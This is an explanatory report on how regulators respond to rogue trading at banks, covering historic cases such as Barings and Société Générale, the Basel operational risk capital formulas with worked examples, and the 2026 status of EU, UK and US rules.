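# Regulatory responses to rogue trading: capital charges, control guidance and the personal accountability of executives

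## What is rogue trading, and how can regulators act on it?

Rogue trading is trading beyond what an employer has authorised, usually by an employee who conceals the positions or the losses. The best-known rogue trader is Nick Leeson, who ran the Singapore futures subsidiary of Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old. His hidden losses brought down the whole group in February 1995. Later that year the Japanese bank Daiwa disclosed that one of its New York traders had concealed losses for eleven years, and Allied Irish Banks, Société Générale and UBS have since made similar disclosures. Regulators have responded by requiring banks to hold capital against such losses and telling them how to control their trading floors. In Britain, under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR), they also hold named executives personally accountable for the parts of the bank they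 run.

### What counts as rogue trading

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and bank supervisors agree international standards, classes rogue trading as internal fraud. Internal fraud is a type of operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people and systems, or from external events. Operational risk also includes software failures and earthquakes. Banks distinguish it from credit risk, the chance that a borrower or trading partner fails to pay, and from market risk, the chance of an ordinary trading loss. A trader who buys shares within the bank's limits and loses money when their price falls has made an ordinary loss and is not a rogue trader.

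A large loss isn't necessarily a sign of rogue trading either. Krawiec's *The Return of the Rogue* (2009), a law review article on how banks measure operational risk, cites a loss of $65 billion at Citigroup in the American mortgage crisis. The press blamed it on poor risk controls and a culture of risk-taking, and no rogue employee was involved. Honest mistakes don't count as rogue trading, even when they lose a lot of money. In 2005 a trader at the Japanese firm Mizuho meant to sell one share at 610,000 yen but offered 610,000 shares at one yen each, and Mizuho lost $350 million buying them back. Krawiec points out that people usually report or catch such mistakes straight away, which keeps the losses manageable. Concealment prevents this early discovery, so losses can grow.

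It can be hard to establish whether a trade was unauthorised. Sumitomo, a Japanese trading company, reported losses of $2.6 billion on copper and said that its chief copper trader, Yasuo Hamanaka, had acted without his superiors' knowledge. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, declined to make any finding on that claim. Its 1998 settlement order, *In the Matter of Sumitomo Corporation*, held the company liable regardless, on the ground that a company acts through its employees. Employers have an interest in calling ruinous trades unauthorised. Krawiec suggests that some firms may even tolerate unauthorised positions because these offer "plausible deniability" and avoid the capital requirements that apply to large declared positions.

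Deceit that begins with one trader may also spread to senior managers. Daiwa's senior management learned of the New York losses in July 1995 and ordered staff to hide them from the American authorities for almost two months, according to *Daiwa Bank and the Supervision of Foreign Banks* (Helfer, 1995). This was testimony to Congress by the head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits.

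### How a hidden position becomes the bank's loss

Suppose a bank sets a trader a position limit that lets him hold share-index futures worth up to £10 million. A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date, and each day the exchange makes a buyer pay in cash for any fall in its value. The trader works in the front office, where staff buy and sell. The back office records each trade, confirms it with the other party and sends the payments.

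Suppose a trader buys futures worth £100 million, ten times his limit, and hides the excess by entering an invented sale of £90 million in the bank's records. The records now show a net position of £10 million. When the market falls by 5 per cent, he loses £5 million, but the records show a loss of only £500,000. The exchange requires the full £5 million in cash, which he gets by telling head office that a customer needs the money. He would lose his job if he confessed, but a recovery in the market would wipe out the loss, so he doubles the position to £200 million. The market falls another 10 per cent, bringing his total loss to £25 million.

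Whether the bank survives depends on its capital, which is shareholders' money and similar funding that absorbs losses. If the bank has assets of £500 million and owes £480 million to depositors and other lenders, its capital is £20 million. A loss of £25 million uses up all of it and leaves depositors and lenders £5 million short, unless somebody else covers the shortfall.

The fraud at Barings took little more ingenuity than this example. Leeson ran both the trading and the back office, so he could hide losing trades in secret accounts. The money came from London. Kenneth Clarke, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament that Barings' managers believed they were lending more than £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million in collateral, and did not ask why (Hansard, 1995).

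Barings' hidden losses grew fastest just before its collapse, and that speed matters for everything regulators have tried since. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarises the official British inquiry, puts the losses at just over £200 million at the end of 1994, against group capital of about £350 million. Barings might have survived if it had found them then. Two months later the losses had reached £827 million, and a quarter of the group's eventual gross losses came on a single day.

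### The main cases

In the table below, the Barings figures come from the Reserve Bank of Australia. The Daiwa figures come from the Federal Reserve's enforcement papers (1995), which rely on the trader's confession. The Sumitomo loss comes from the CFTC's order, and the length of Sumitomo's concealment comes from Time (2012). The Société Générale loss comes from Krawiec. The Allfirst and UBS losses are as the banks reported them.

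| Case | Loss | Hidden for | Regulatory measure that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barings, 1995 | £827 million; £927 million after closing all positions | About 2½ years | Boca Declaration on sharing information between futures regulators (1996); Basel II capital charge (2004) |
| Daiwa, 1995 | About $1.1 billion | 11 years | Closure of Daiwa's US business; Federal Reserve guidance on compulsory absence (1996) |
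| Sumitomo, 1996 | $2.6 billion | About 10 years | London and Tokyo Communiqués on commodity futures markets (1996, 1997) |
| Allfirst (Allied Irish Banks), 2002 | $691 million | About 5 years | Basel II capital charge, already in draft |
| Société Générale, 2008 | Over $7 billion | From 2005 | European guidelines on trading controls (2010) |
| UBS, 2011 | $2.3 billion | Up to 3 years | Fine from the UK regulator (2012); SMCR for banks (2016) |

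The last column records the order of events, and the causal link is clearer in some rows than in others. IOSCO's *The Application of the Tokyo Communiqué to Exchange-Traded Financial Derivatives Contracts* (1998), a report from the international body of securities regulators, explicitly links the work on commodity markets to Sumitomo's losses. Born (2001), a former head of the CFTC, writes in *International Regulatory Responses to Derivative Crises* that regulators designed the Boca Declaration for events like those at Barings. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) mentions recent trading losses from illegal activities but names no bank. Basel II, the Committee's second set of capital standards, was the first to cover operational risk. Krawiec attributes the new charge partly to Barings and partly to the attacks on the World Trade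 Center, but the attacks can at most have strengthened the case, since the Committee had published its proposal in January 2001. The SMCR's origins extend well beyond the UBS case.

### Why regulators intervene when the bank already pays

A bank that fails to control its traders loses its own money, and Goodhart (2001), an economist at the London School of Economics, asks in *Operational Risk* why the state should do anything more. Supervisors worry about bank failures mainly because one can set off others. When a bank collapses on bad property loans, depositors at other property lenders take fright. Fraud does not spread panic in this way. When Leeson's positions at Barings came to light, nobody could tell which other bank, if any, had a similar trader, so depositors had no particular bank to run from. Shareholders, bondholders and management bore the Barings loss, and depositors lost nothing.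 Goodhart argues that if outsiders bear no loss, the owners can decide for themselves how much capital to keep against fraud.

Goodhart also gives the main reply, which is that the failure of one very large institution can disturb distant markets (the Barings shock was felt mainly on the Osaka futures market), and that thin capital makes every bank more fragile whatever the source of the loss. The Basel Committee was about to let sophisticated banks hold less capital against credit and market risk, and he suspected that its new emphasis on operational risk was partly a "smoke-screen" for putting the capital back. He may well be right about the Committee's motive, but that does not settle whether outsiders need protecting.

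The safety of Barings' depositors is weaker evidence on that question than it first appears, because it depended on finding a buyer for the bank. Barings lost £927 million against capital of about £350 million, leaving a gap of more than £500 million. ING, a Dutch bank, took over the group, and Clarke told Parliament that the takeover had averted the prospect of far greater loss.

In other cases, outsiders bore losses directly. Daiwa's trader, Toshihide Iguchi, also ran the department that held securities for customers, and according to the Federal Reserve's papers he confessed to selling some of them to cover his losses. At Sumitomo, the CFTC found that Hamanaka and an American copper merchant tried to rescue the company's position by buying as much as all the copper in the London Metal Exchange's warehouses, which drove the price to artificial levels. Copper sold for around $2,800 a tonne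 at its high and for less than $2,000 after Sumitomo announced Hamanaka's dismissal. Manufacturers and consumers who had never dealt with Sumitomo had been paying the difference. Sumitomo paid $150 million to settle the American case without admitting or denying the findings (CFTC, 1998).

Banks may also not want to look for rogue trading. Krawiec argues that some of the conditions that make it likely may also make traders more profitable, though she describes her evidence as limited. She therefore rejects, for rogue trading, the usual argument against regulating operational risk, which is that banks earn nothing from it, unlike market risk, and so already have reason to prevent it until prevention costs more than it saves. She accepts that argument for routine errors, since no bank profits from a crashed computer. Barings fits her account of rogue trading closely. Its management once acknowledged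 that more than 60 per cent of the revenue of its worldwide derivatives business came from Leeson's supposedly low-risk trading between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, and did not question how such trading could earn so much. The bank's draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit of £102 million after an equal sum had gone into the bonus pool, but left out £185 million of that year's losses.

The bank's shareholders bear the loss when it finally appears. In the years before that, managers receive bonuses based on the false profits, and an inquiry into the star trader would put those bonuses at risk. This conflict of interest seems the strongest reason to regulate, since it explains why a bank that rogue trading can destroy may still do too little to prevent it.

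### Three ways to act

Supervisors are poorly placed to catch rogue traders directly. American examiners inspected Daiwa's insured subsidiary, Daiwa Bank Trust Company, ten times between 1984 and 1994 and criticised its policies and controls every time, yet they missed some $97 million in trading losses that its managers had moved offshore. Helfer told Congress that examinations are not designed to find fraud by people determined to defeat them. Statistical returns are not much more useful when a quarter of a rogue trader's loss can occur in one day. Capital charges, control guidance and personal accountability therefore all work through the bank, and each targets a different party within it.

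A capital requirement acts on a bank's shareholders. It sets the minimum that the bank must fund with loss-absorbing money, and Basel II added an amount for operational risk. In the example above, another £10 million of capital would have let the bank survive the £25 million loss with £5 million to spare. Capital protects the bank regardless of how dishonest the trader is or how lax his managers are, provided the loss does not exceed it. Capital is also expensive, because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do, so a bank would have a reason to tighten its controls if doing so lowered its requirement. A formula based only on a bank's income, for example, would not create this incentive, because it would set the same requirement for careful and careless banks with the same income.

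Regulators use guidance on controls to act on the organisation, setting out where checks can stop a hidden trade from turning into a loss. In the example, the invented £90 million sale would have failed on the first day if the back office had reported to someone other than the trader and confirmed each trade with the other party. A daily comparison of the trader's positions with the bank's own records would have exposed the breach of his limit, and an independent check on requests for cash would have stopped the funding. The Federal Reserve's 1996 guidance calls for staff in sensitive posts to be away for two consecutive weeks each year, because most frauds need the wrongdoer's continual presence.

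All of this depends on the bank doing what it is told. Barings' internal auditors recommended in 1994 that Leeson give up the back office, but Barings left him in charge of it. Daiwa's New York branch assured the Federal Reserve in writing that it had separated trading from the safekeeping of securities, but continued to combine them.

Personal accountability targets the people who make such choices. The inquiry found that throughout 1994 nobody at Barings accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities. He reported along several lines, and each manager could suppose that another was watching. Those responsible lost their jobs only after the bank had collapsed. Under the SMCR, a bank must record in advance what each senior manager is responsible for, and regulators can penalise a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. An executive deciding whether to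 ask an awkward question about a profitable trader therefore risks a penalty by not asking it, even if the trader is never caught while that executive is in charge.

The three measures also differ in whom they cover. Capital requirements and supervisory guidance of this kind apply to banks, and Sumitomo, which had one of the largest losses in the table, was not a bank. Regulators responded to that case by monitoring the copper market more closely. Such monitoring might have revealed the size of Hamanaka's position, but not whether his employer knew about it.

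## How does the Basel capital charge for operational risk work?

The Basel Committee's first capital standard, from 1988, had no separate charge for fraud or failed systems. It required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their assets, after weighting each asset for its risk. Power (2003), in *The Invention of Operational Risk*, finds no rationale for the 8 per cent except that it roughly matched what banks already held. In 1996 the Committee let banks use their own models to calculate capital for market risk, but banks still had to cover losses from rogue trading, floods and lost paperwork from their general capital.

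### From the 1999 proposal to the 2004 accord

In June 1999 the Committee proposed a replacement for the 1988 standard, with a separate charge for operational risk. A more detailed paper in January 2001 set the charge at about 20 per cent of the minimum capital that banks then had to hold, a ratio the Committee took from existing practice. A bank with a minimum of €10 billion would have held €2 billion of it against operational risk.

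The banks opposed this, and cost was only one of their reasons. Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, describes disputes over what operational risk was, whether anyone could measure it and whether capital was the right response. The definition in the January 2001 paper covered "direct or indirect loss", and almost any business disappointment can count as an indirect loss. The definition now in force, in the BIS's *Definitions and application*, covers only "loss". (The BIS is the Bank for International Settlements, which houses the Committee and publishes its standards.)

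Missing data were a harder problem. The Committee surveyed 30 banks in 1998 and learned that large losses were rare and that nobody had an adequate historical series of them. It conceded that banks' internal measurement was "still in the dark". Banks added that past losses are a poor guide to future ones if a bank has since tightened its controls. Some wanted insurance to cover part of the risk, but supervisors thought that insurers had too little capital to take it on and that a single large claim could close the market. Banks also distrusted gamma, a proposed factor that would have let supervisors adjust a bank's own calculation, and the Committee withdrew it.

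In September 2001 the Committee published a working paper that cut the benchmark from 20 to 12 per cent and introduced the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), which let approved banks calculate the charge with their own models. After a trial run in late 2002 and a third consultation in 2003, it issued the final Basel II accord in June 2004. The cut addressed the complaint about cost but not the lack of data, which was especially severe for rogue trading.

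One aim of the trial run was to check that total capital in the banking system would stay about the same. The Committee therefore worked backwards from the amount of capital it wanted banks to hold, rather than starting from an estimate of what rogue traders cost. This fits Goodhart's suspicion that the charge was partly meant to replace capital lost elsewhere in the reform.

### Did Barings create the category?

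Power thinks regulators first separated out operational risk as a category, and that they and the industry could then go back to Barings and Daiwa and describe them as failures of operational risk management. Leeson did not unwittingly invent operational risk, in his view, because the Committee was already reconsidering the 1988 standard, and an American body that writes standards for internal control had used the term "operations risk" in 1991. In Power's account, the cases gave the new category a history and a standard example.

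Some of his evidence is weak. He found that only two of ten large banks had mentioned operational risk in their annual reports before 1998, but he calls the sample non-systematic. A three-year delay is also about what one would expect if Barings had set off a slow regulatory process, so the dates can't show whether it did.

The contents of the operational risk category support Power's view better. If regulators had set out to prevent another Barings, they would have had little reason to put earthquakes, software failures and employment disputes in the same category. Power does not deny that Barings mattered. A dramatic failure can win support for a rule that officials were already considering, which is compatible with Krawiec's view that the charge owed something to Barings.

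Power also noticed that, although people talked about Leeson, the work soon moved away from his example. Banks collected data on moderately frequent, moderately large losses, such as card fraud and fines for mis-selling, because they could count and model those.

### The Basel II methods

Basel II gave banks three ways to calculate the charge, and the Committee wanted them to move from the simplest towards the most sophisticated. American and British rules still contain parts of this scheme in late 2026.

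The simplest was the basic indicator approach:

Charge = 15% × average annual gross income over the last three years

Gross income means net interest income plus net income from other sources, before operating expenses and provisions for bad loans. The bank leaves out any year in which gross income is zero or negative. A bank with gross income of €20 billion in each of the three years has a charge of €3 billion.

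Under the standardised approach, a bank divided its gross income among eight business lines and multiplied each part by a percentage called beta.

| Business line | Beta |
|---|---|
| Corporate finance | 18% |
| Trading and sales | 18% |
| Payment and settlement | 18% |
| Commercial banking | 15% |
| Agency services, such as holding securities for clients | 15% |
| Retail banking | 12% |
| Asset management | 12% |
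| Retail brokerage | 12% |

The BIS text describes beta as a proxy for the industry-wide relationship between a business line's losses and its income. If the bank with €20 billion of income earns €8 billion from trading and sales and €12 billion from retail banking, its charge is 18 per cent of the first amount plus 12 per cent of the second, or €2.88 billion. The calculation reflects the danger of a trading floor only through the higher beta for trading, which is the same for every bank regardless of who does the trading.

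In both of these methods income stands in for risk, and that can produce a perverse result. Suppose the same bank discovers an unauthorised trading loss of €4.9 billion and books it as negative trading income. Gross income for the year falls to €15.1 billion and the three-year average to about €18.4 billion. Under the basic indicator approach the charge drops from €3 billion to about €2.76 billion, just after the bank has learned that its controls do not work. (If the bank can treat the loss as an extraordinary item, which the definition of gross income leaves out, the charge stays where it was.)

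The AMA replaced these fixed percentages with the bank's own model, subject to its supervisor's approval. The Committee fixed the target and left the technique largely to the bank. The charge had to be large enough that operational losses in a single year would exceed it with a probability of only 0.1 per cent, or once in a thousand years. Banks commonly reached that figure by combining an estimate of how often losses happen (frequency) with an estimate of how large they are (severity):

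1. For each kind of loss, the bank estimates a probability distribution for the number of losses in a year and another for the size of each loss.
2. A computer draws a number of losses, N, for one imaginary year. It then draws a size for each and adds them up: S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N.
3. It repeats this for, say, a million imaginary years and ranks the totals.
4. The charge is the total that only 1,000 of the million years exceed.

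A bank had to draw on its own loss records, losses at other banks, scenarios that its experts devised, and judgements about its business environment and controls. It could reduce the resulting charge by up to 20 per cent to account for its insurance.

This method is very hard to apply to rogue trading. Suppose a bank expects an unauthorised trading loss of more than €1 billion once in 50 years, a 2 per cent chance in any one year. The loss that has a 0.1 per cent chance of being exceeded in a year is then the size that one in twenty of these rare losses would exceed. If the chance of such a loss exceeding x billion euros is x^(−1.5), a typical shape for very large losses, that size is about €7.4 billion.

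If the bank assumes one such loss in 200 years, it needs enough capital to cover four in five of these losses, and the charge falls to about €2.9 billion. The two charges differ by a factor of two and a half, but the bank can't tell from its own history which assumption is right. A decade without such a loss is likely under either assumption, with a chance of 82 per cent if the losses occur once in 50 years on average and 95 per cent if they occur once in 200.

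Banks tried to overcome this by pooling their loss data. Power points out that a model built on other banks' losses describes the industry, while the AMA was meant to measure the individual bank. The Committee dropped the AMA from its standards in December 2017 because it considered the models too complex and their results too hard to compare.

### Where unauthorised trading sits among the event types

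Basel II also gave banks a common scheme for recording losses, and the Committee has kept it. The scheme has seven event types:

- internal fraud
- external fraud
- employment practices and workplace safety
- clients, products and business practices
- damage to physical assets
- business disruption and system failures
- execution, delivery and process management

Rogue trading falls under unauthorised activity, one of the two branches of internal fraud. The other is theft and fraud. The Committee's examples of unauthorised activity are transactions that staff deliberately fail to report, unauthorised types of transaction that lose money, and positions that staff deliberately misvalue. An honest mistake, such as Mizuho's mistyped share order, would go under execution, delivery and process management.

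The Committee treats the whole of a rogue trading loss as operational, including the part caused by the market moving the wrong way. The same loss on an authorised trade would not enter the operational loss record. When a bank concludes that a trade was unauthorised, it therefore moves the loss from one part of the capital calculation to another, and the Sumitomo case showed that outsiders may find that conclusion hard to check.

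### The current formula

The Basel Committee's December 2017 standard, *Minimum capital requirements for operational risk*, replaced all the Basel II methods with a single one. Its international start date was 1 January 2023. Under the standard, banks calculate the charge from a measure of their size and a measure of their past losses.

The measure of size is the business indicator. A bank calculates it from its financial statements as the sum of three parts, each averaged over three years:

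- an interest part, which is net interest income (up to a ceiling of 2.25 per cent of interest-earning assets) plus dividends
- a services part, which is the larger of fee income and fee expense, plus the larger of other operating income and other operating expense
- a financial part, which is the net profit or loss on the trading book plus the net profit or loss on the banking book, with any minus signs removed

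Removing the minus signs deals with the oddity in the old methods. A bank that loses €2 billion on its trading book now counts as having the same volume of business as one that makes €2 billion. The Committee still adjusts the details, and in March 2026 it clarified how banks should treat rent from investment properties, according to A&O Shearman's *BCBS finalises technical amendment to Basel framework* (2026).

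The bank then applies a percentage to each slice of the indicator, much as a taxpayer does with income tax bands.

| Slice of the business indicator | Percentage |
|---|---|
| Up to €1 billion | 12% |
| From €1 billion to €30 billion | 15% |
| Above €30 billion | 18% |

Banks calculate the business indicator component by applying percentages to their business indicator. These percentages rise with the size of the bank, whereas the old betas varied with the type of business. A trading firm and a mortgage lender with the same business indicator therefore now have the same component.

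Past losses enter through the loss component:

Loss component = 15 × average annual operational losses over the last ten years

The bank counts each loss after deducting any money it has recovered, and it can leave out losses below €20,000. All seven event types count equally, so a euro lost to a rogue trader has the same effect on the charge as a euro lost to a flood.

The internal loss multiplier compares the two components:

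Multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (loss component ÷ business indicator component)^0.8)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is its base, about 2.718. The charge is the business indicator component times the multiplier.

If the two components are equal, the bracket equals e and the multiplier is one, so past losses do not change the charge. A bank with no recorded losses has a multiplier of ln(e − 1), or about 0.54, which cuts the charge by about 46 per cent, the largest possible reduction. The multiplier has no upper limit, but the power of 0.8 and the logarithm make it grow more slowly than the losses.

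For banks with an indicator of €1 billion or less, the charge is 12 per cent of the indicator, and the bank's loss record does not affect it unless the national supervisor decides otherwise. Barings would probably have been in this group, where the highest charge is €120 million, a small fraction of what Leeson lost.

National supervisors may also set the multiplier at one for every bank. This option has proved more important than any other part of the formula.

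### A worked example

A bank with a business indicator of €20 billion and ordinary operational losses of €200 million a year would have an indicator component of €2.97 billion, made up of 12 per cent of the first €1 billion (€0.12 billion) and 15 per cent of the remaining €19 billion (€2.85 billion). Its loss component would be 15 times its annual losses, or €3 billion. Because the two components are almost equal, the multiplier would be about 1.003 and the charge about €2.98 billion.

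The bank then discovers an unauthorised trading loss of €4.9 billion, the amount Société Générale lost in 2008. Its ordinary losses continue as before, so its losses over ten years now total €6.9 billion, an average of €690 million a year.

| | Before the trading loss | While the loss is in the ten-year window |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual losses | €200 million | €690 million |
| Loss component | €3.00 billion | €10.35 billion |
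| Loss component ÷ indicator component | 1.01 | 3.48 |
| Multiplier | 1.003 | 1.489 |
| Charge | €2.98 billion | €4.42 billion |
| Charge with the multiplier fixed at one | €2.97 billion | €2.97 billion |

With the full formula, the charge rises by about €1.44 billion, or 48 per cent, and stays at that level for ten years. It then falls back to €2.98 billion in one step, when the loss leaves the window. A loss twice as large would have raised the charge to about €5.27 billion, so the second €4.9 billion would have added only €0.84 billion.

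Where the supervisor has fixed the multiplier at one, the charge does not change if the business indicator stays at €20 billion, as the table assumes. In practice, the loss could raise the indicator, because the Committee counts operational losses among other operating expenses, which can enter the services part. Even if the whole loss were included, averaging over three years and the 15 per cent rate would limit the increase in the charge to about €245 million, and the increase would disappear after three years.

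The €2.98 billion that the bank had to hold beforehand was smaller than the loss. That alone would not have ruined it, because a bank's capital is a single pool, and the amounts held for credit and market risk can also absorb a trader's losses. Under the full formula, however, the bank loses €4.9 billion of capital and its requirement rises by €1.44 billion, so its capital relative to the minimum falls by €6.34 billion. With the multiplier at one, it falls by €4.9 billion.

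A bank needs more capital than the charge itself. Regulators set capital requirements as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, so a bank multiplies the charge by 12.5, the inverse of 8 per cent, and adds the result to those assets. A charge of €2.97 billion becomes about €37 billion of risk-weighted assets. If the bank's total requirement, including buffers, is 12 per cent, it needs about €4.5 billion of capital to support them.

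### What the EU, the UK and the US apply

The Basel Committee cannot make law, and each jurisdiction decides how to carry out its standards. The main positions in early December 2026 are as follows.

| Jurisdiction | Rule for operational risk | Do a bank's own losses change the formula's result? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | New formula since 1 January 2025 | No |
| UK | Basel II methods until the end of 2026, new formula from 1 January 2027 | Only in AMA models, and not at all from 2027 |
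| US | AMA for the largest banks, with a new formula proposed | In AMA models now, but not under the proposal |
| Australia | New formula since 1 January 2023 | No |
| Canada | New formula since 1 February 2023 | Yes |

The Australian and Canadian entries come from the *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* published by ORX, an association of banks that pools data on operational losses. Canada is the exception in this group. The example bank's charge would rise after the trading loss if it were Canadian, but not if it were in the EU.

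In the EU, the amended Capital Requirements Regulation (Regulation 2024/1623) sets the charge equal to the business indicator component and disregards past losses. The legislators said they chose this for simplicity and equal treatment across member states. Banks with a business indicator of €750 million or more must still calculate their annual operational losses, so supervisors can see their loss records.

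The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has made the same choice. *UK Basel 3.1*, the consultancy Katalysys' summary of the PRA's near-final rules of December 2023, lists the basic indicator approach, the standardised approach and the AMA as the methods the new formula will replace. The start date was then July 2025, but the PRA later moved it to 1 January 2027, so British banks will use the Basel II methods for only a few more weeks.

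Supervisors can still react to a scandal even with the multiplier fixed at one. Power notes that they have traditionally required more than the minimum capital from banks with weak controls, and Basel II kept that authority in a separate part of the framework. Supervisors decide whether to require more by judging the particular bank, not by applying a formula.

In the United States, the nine largest and most international banking groups calculate their capital requirements twice, once with internal models, including the AMA, and once with the American standardised approach, which has no operational risk charge. They must meet the higher requirement. This is usually the standardised one, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), a letter to the regulators from five business associations, most of them representing banks. The AMA result has therefore seldom decided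 how much capital an American bank needs. However, the Federal Reserve's annual stress test, which sets an additional buffer, does take account of operational losses.

On 19 March 2026 the Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank regulators proposed to abolish the model-based calculation. *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, a memo to the Federal Reserve's board by Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026), describes a single replacement calculation with an explicit operational risk requirement based on a bank's income and expenses. The Federal Reserve's official summary, *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), links the requirement to business volume, with reductions for activities such as investment management that have had lower operational losses.

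The 2026 American proposal uses the Basel percentages, with steps at $1 billion and $30 billion. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sets out the calculation as 12.5 times the indicator component, with no loss multiplier. An American draft from 2023 included a multiplier but would not have let it fall below one, so a bank's loss record could have raised its requirement but not lowered it. The 2026 proposal formally withdraws that draft. Banks would still have to collect and report their losses, as Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration* explains, and keep an operational risk function independent of the business lines.

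The banks want a lower charge. The Bank Policy Institute argues that the proposal and the stress test would together make them hold capital twice for the same losses, and it asks for a uniform rate of 12 per cent. It estimates that this would cut the largest banks' risk-weighted assets by $272 billion, or about $22 billion of capital at the basic 8 per cent capital requirement. It calculates that the two requirements together would equal 20.9 per cent of eight large banks' annual revenue, compared with operational losses of 15.5 per cent in 2008, the worst year on record. The institute adds that even the 2008 figure overstates the impact at the time, because the ORX data assign to that year many legal losses that banks recognised later.

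The comparison adds up losses across eight banks, which makes it less useful for rogue trading. Unauthorised trading typically causes a loss at a single bank, and other banks' capital can't absorb it. In the worked example, the €4.9 billion loss equals 24.5 per cent of the business indicator, well above the combined figure that the banks consider excessive. There may be a good case against counting the same risk twice, but an industry total doesn't show how much capital one bank needs.

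The regulators expect their plans to reduce capital requirements modestly overall. Aiken and colleagues estimate that the largest banks' requirement for common equity, the strongest form of capital, would fall by 4.8 per cent once changes to the stress test and to the surcharge on the biggest banks are included. The Bank Policy Institute quotes the regulators' estimate that the requirement for operational risk alone would rise by about 14.9 per cent, even after the changes to the stress test. Other critics think the package is too lenient. Phillip Basil of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told American Banker's *Banks get operational risk relief in Basel proposal* that it "really misses the mark".

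The American rule was nearly complete but not final at the start of December 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified to the House Financial Services Committee on 1 December. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reports that she expected to finish the rule before the end of the year, while EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that she expected to finish "shortly" and gave no date. The banks have asked that the rule not become compulsory before January 2028.

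## Does a capital charge give banks a reason to prevent rogue trading?

If a loss forces a bank to hold more capital, the bank has an extra reason to avoid the loss, and that reason is stronger when capital costs more. In the worked example, an unauthorised trading loss of €4.9 billion raised the bank's capital charge by about €1.44 billion for ten years under the full Basel formula. The bank keeps this money, so holding it as capital costs only the difference between the return shareholders expect and the lower return lenders accept.

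### What a loss costs the bank afterwards

Suppose the difference is 10 per cent a year. The extra capital then costs the bank €144 million a year. With future payments discounted at the same 10 per cent, ten years of this cost are worth about €0.88 billion today:

€144 million × (1 − 1.1^−10) ÷ 0.1 ≈ €0.88 billion

That is 18 per cent of the €4.9 billion the bank has already lost. If buffers bring the total requirement to 12 per cent of risk-weighted assets instead of 8, the figure rises to about 27 per cent. Without buffers, and if capital costs only 5 per cent a year, it is about 11 per cent.

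The higher capital charge would change few decisions, because it adds only 18 per cent to what a bank saves by preventing losses. For example, a control that removed a 2 per cent yearly chance of the €4.9 billion loss would save the bank an average of €98 million a year in losses, plus about €18 million from avoiding the higher charge. The charge would therefore affect the decision only if the control cost between €98 million and €116 million a year. A bank that won't spend €50 million on such a control is ignoring the danger, and a slightly larger penalty is unlikely to change that.

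Some controls cost a lot because they interfere with how traders earn their money. Krawiec describes how Salomon Brothers, an American investment bank, responded to a trading scandal by paying staff up to half their earnings in shares they could not sell for five years. Dozens of employees left, many of them traders, and the bank soon dropped the plan. She thinks banks knowingly tolerate some breaches of trading limits because preventing them would cost too much.

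Even the 18 per cent disappears where past losses do not affect the charge, as in the EU and soon in Britain. Having fewer frauds does not lower a bank's charge there, though doing less business does.

The capital charge is also poorly timed. It rises only when the bank discovers and records the loss, so losses that a trader hides for three years don't affect it during that time. Shareholders then bear the higher charge for ten years, but the managers who collected bonuses on the false profits may have left by then.

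### When banks assess their own risk

The Committee intended the AMA to let a bank with good controls hold less capital before it had lost anything. In the previous section's example, a bank that expected an unauthorised loss above €1 billion once in 50 years needed €7.4 billion of capital, while one that expected it once in 200 years needed €2.9 billion. If capital costs 10 per cent a year, the second bank saves €450 million a year. A bank could make that saving either by improving its controls or by adjusting its estimate.

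Krawiec calls this arrangement enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes and polices its own rules and the state checks that it does so properly. In 2009 she wrote that it was arguably the worst option open to the Committee. In her view, the banks with the worst controls were the least likely to assess their risk honestly, because the people assessing it had often chosen to ignore warning signs while profits were good.

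She considers what the four inputs to an AMA model would have contained at banks with rogue traders. The banks' own loss records would have missed the fraud, since the traders had bypassed the systems that produced them. Data on losses at other banks were available, but the banks with rogue traders had already disregarded the lessons of earlier scandals. She finds it implausible that their experts would have devised a scenario as bad as the eventual loss, or that their managers would have judged their own controls weak enough to allow it.

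Her cases support this. Jérôme Kerviel, the trader at Société Générale, claimed €25 million of profit in 2007 from trading on the bank's own account, but his authorised trades could explain only about €3 million of it. Emails show that his immediate superior knew of some early unauthorised positions and accepted them. At Kidder Peabody, another American investment bank, the record annual profit from one kind of government bond trading was $15 million before Joseph Jett reported fictitious profits of more than that in each of four months.

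All these banks suffered a scandal, so they can't show how many others assessed their risk honestly and avoided one. Krawiec also acknowledges that self-regulation has worked in some other fields. One study she cites found large reductions in toxic chemicals at American plants that had to draw up pollution-prevention plans. But chemical releases are easier to measure than hidden trading positions, so regulators can more easily tell whether a pollution plan is working.

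The simpler Basel II methods did not rely on banks to assess their own risk, but the resulting charges did not reflect that risk any better. Krawiec cites research on National Australia Bank, where a group of currency traders lost A$360 million. Under the basic indicator approach, the bank's charge would have fallen steadily from 2001 to 2004, reaching its lowest point in the year the bank discovered the losses.

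As an alternative, she discusses linking the charge to facts about the trading floor, such as the ratio of back-office to front-office staff or the share of pay that comes from bonuses. A bank would then have to change its actual practices, such as staffing or pay, to reduce its charge. She says regulators would first need more evidence that such measures predict losses.

### What can be said for the charge

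Capital can also absorb losses even if it deters nobody. This is a good defence of a fixed formula but a weaker one of the AMA, because a bank that underestimated its risk under the AMA would have held too little capital to absorb the loss.

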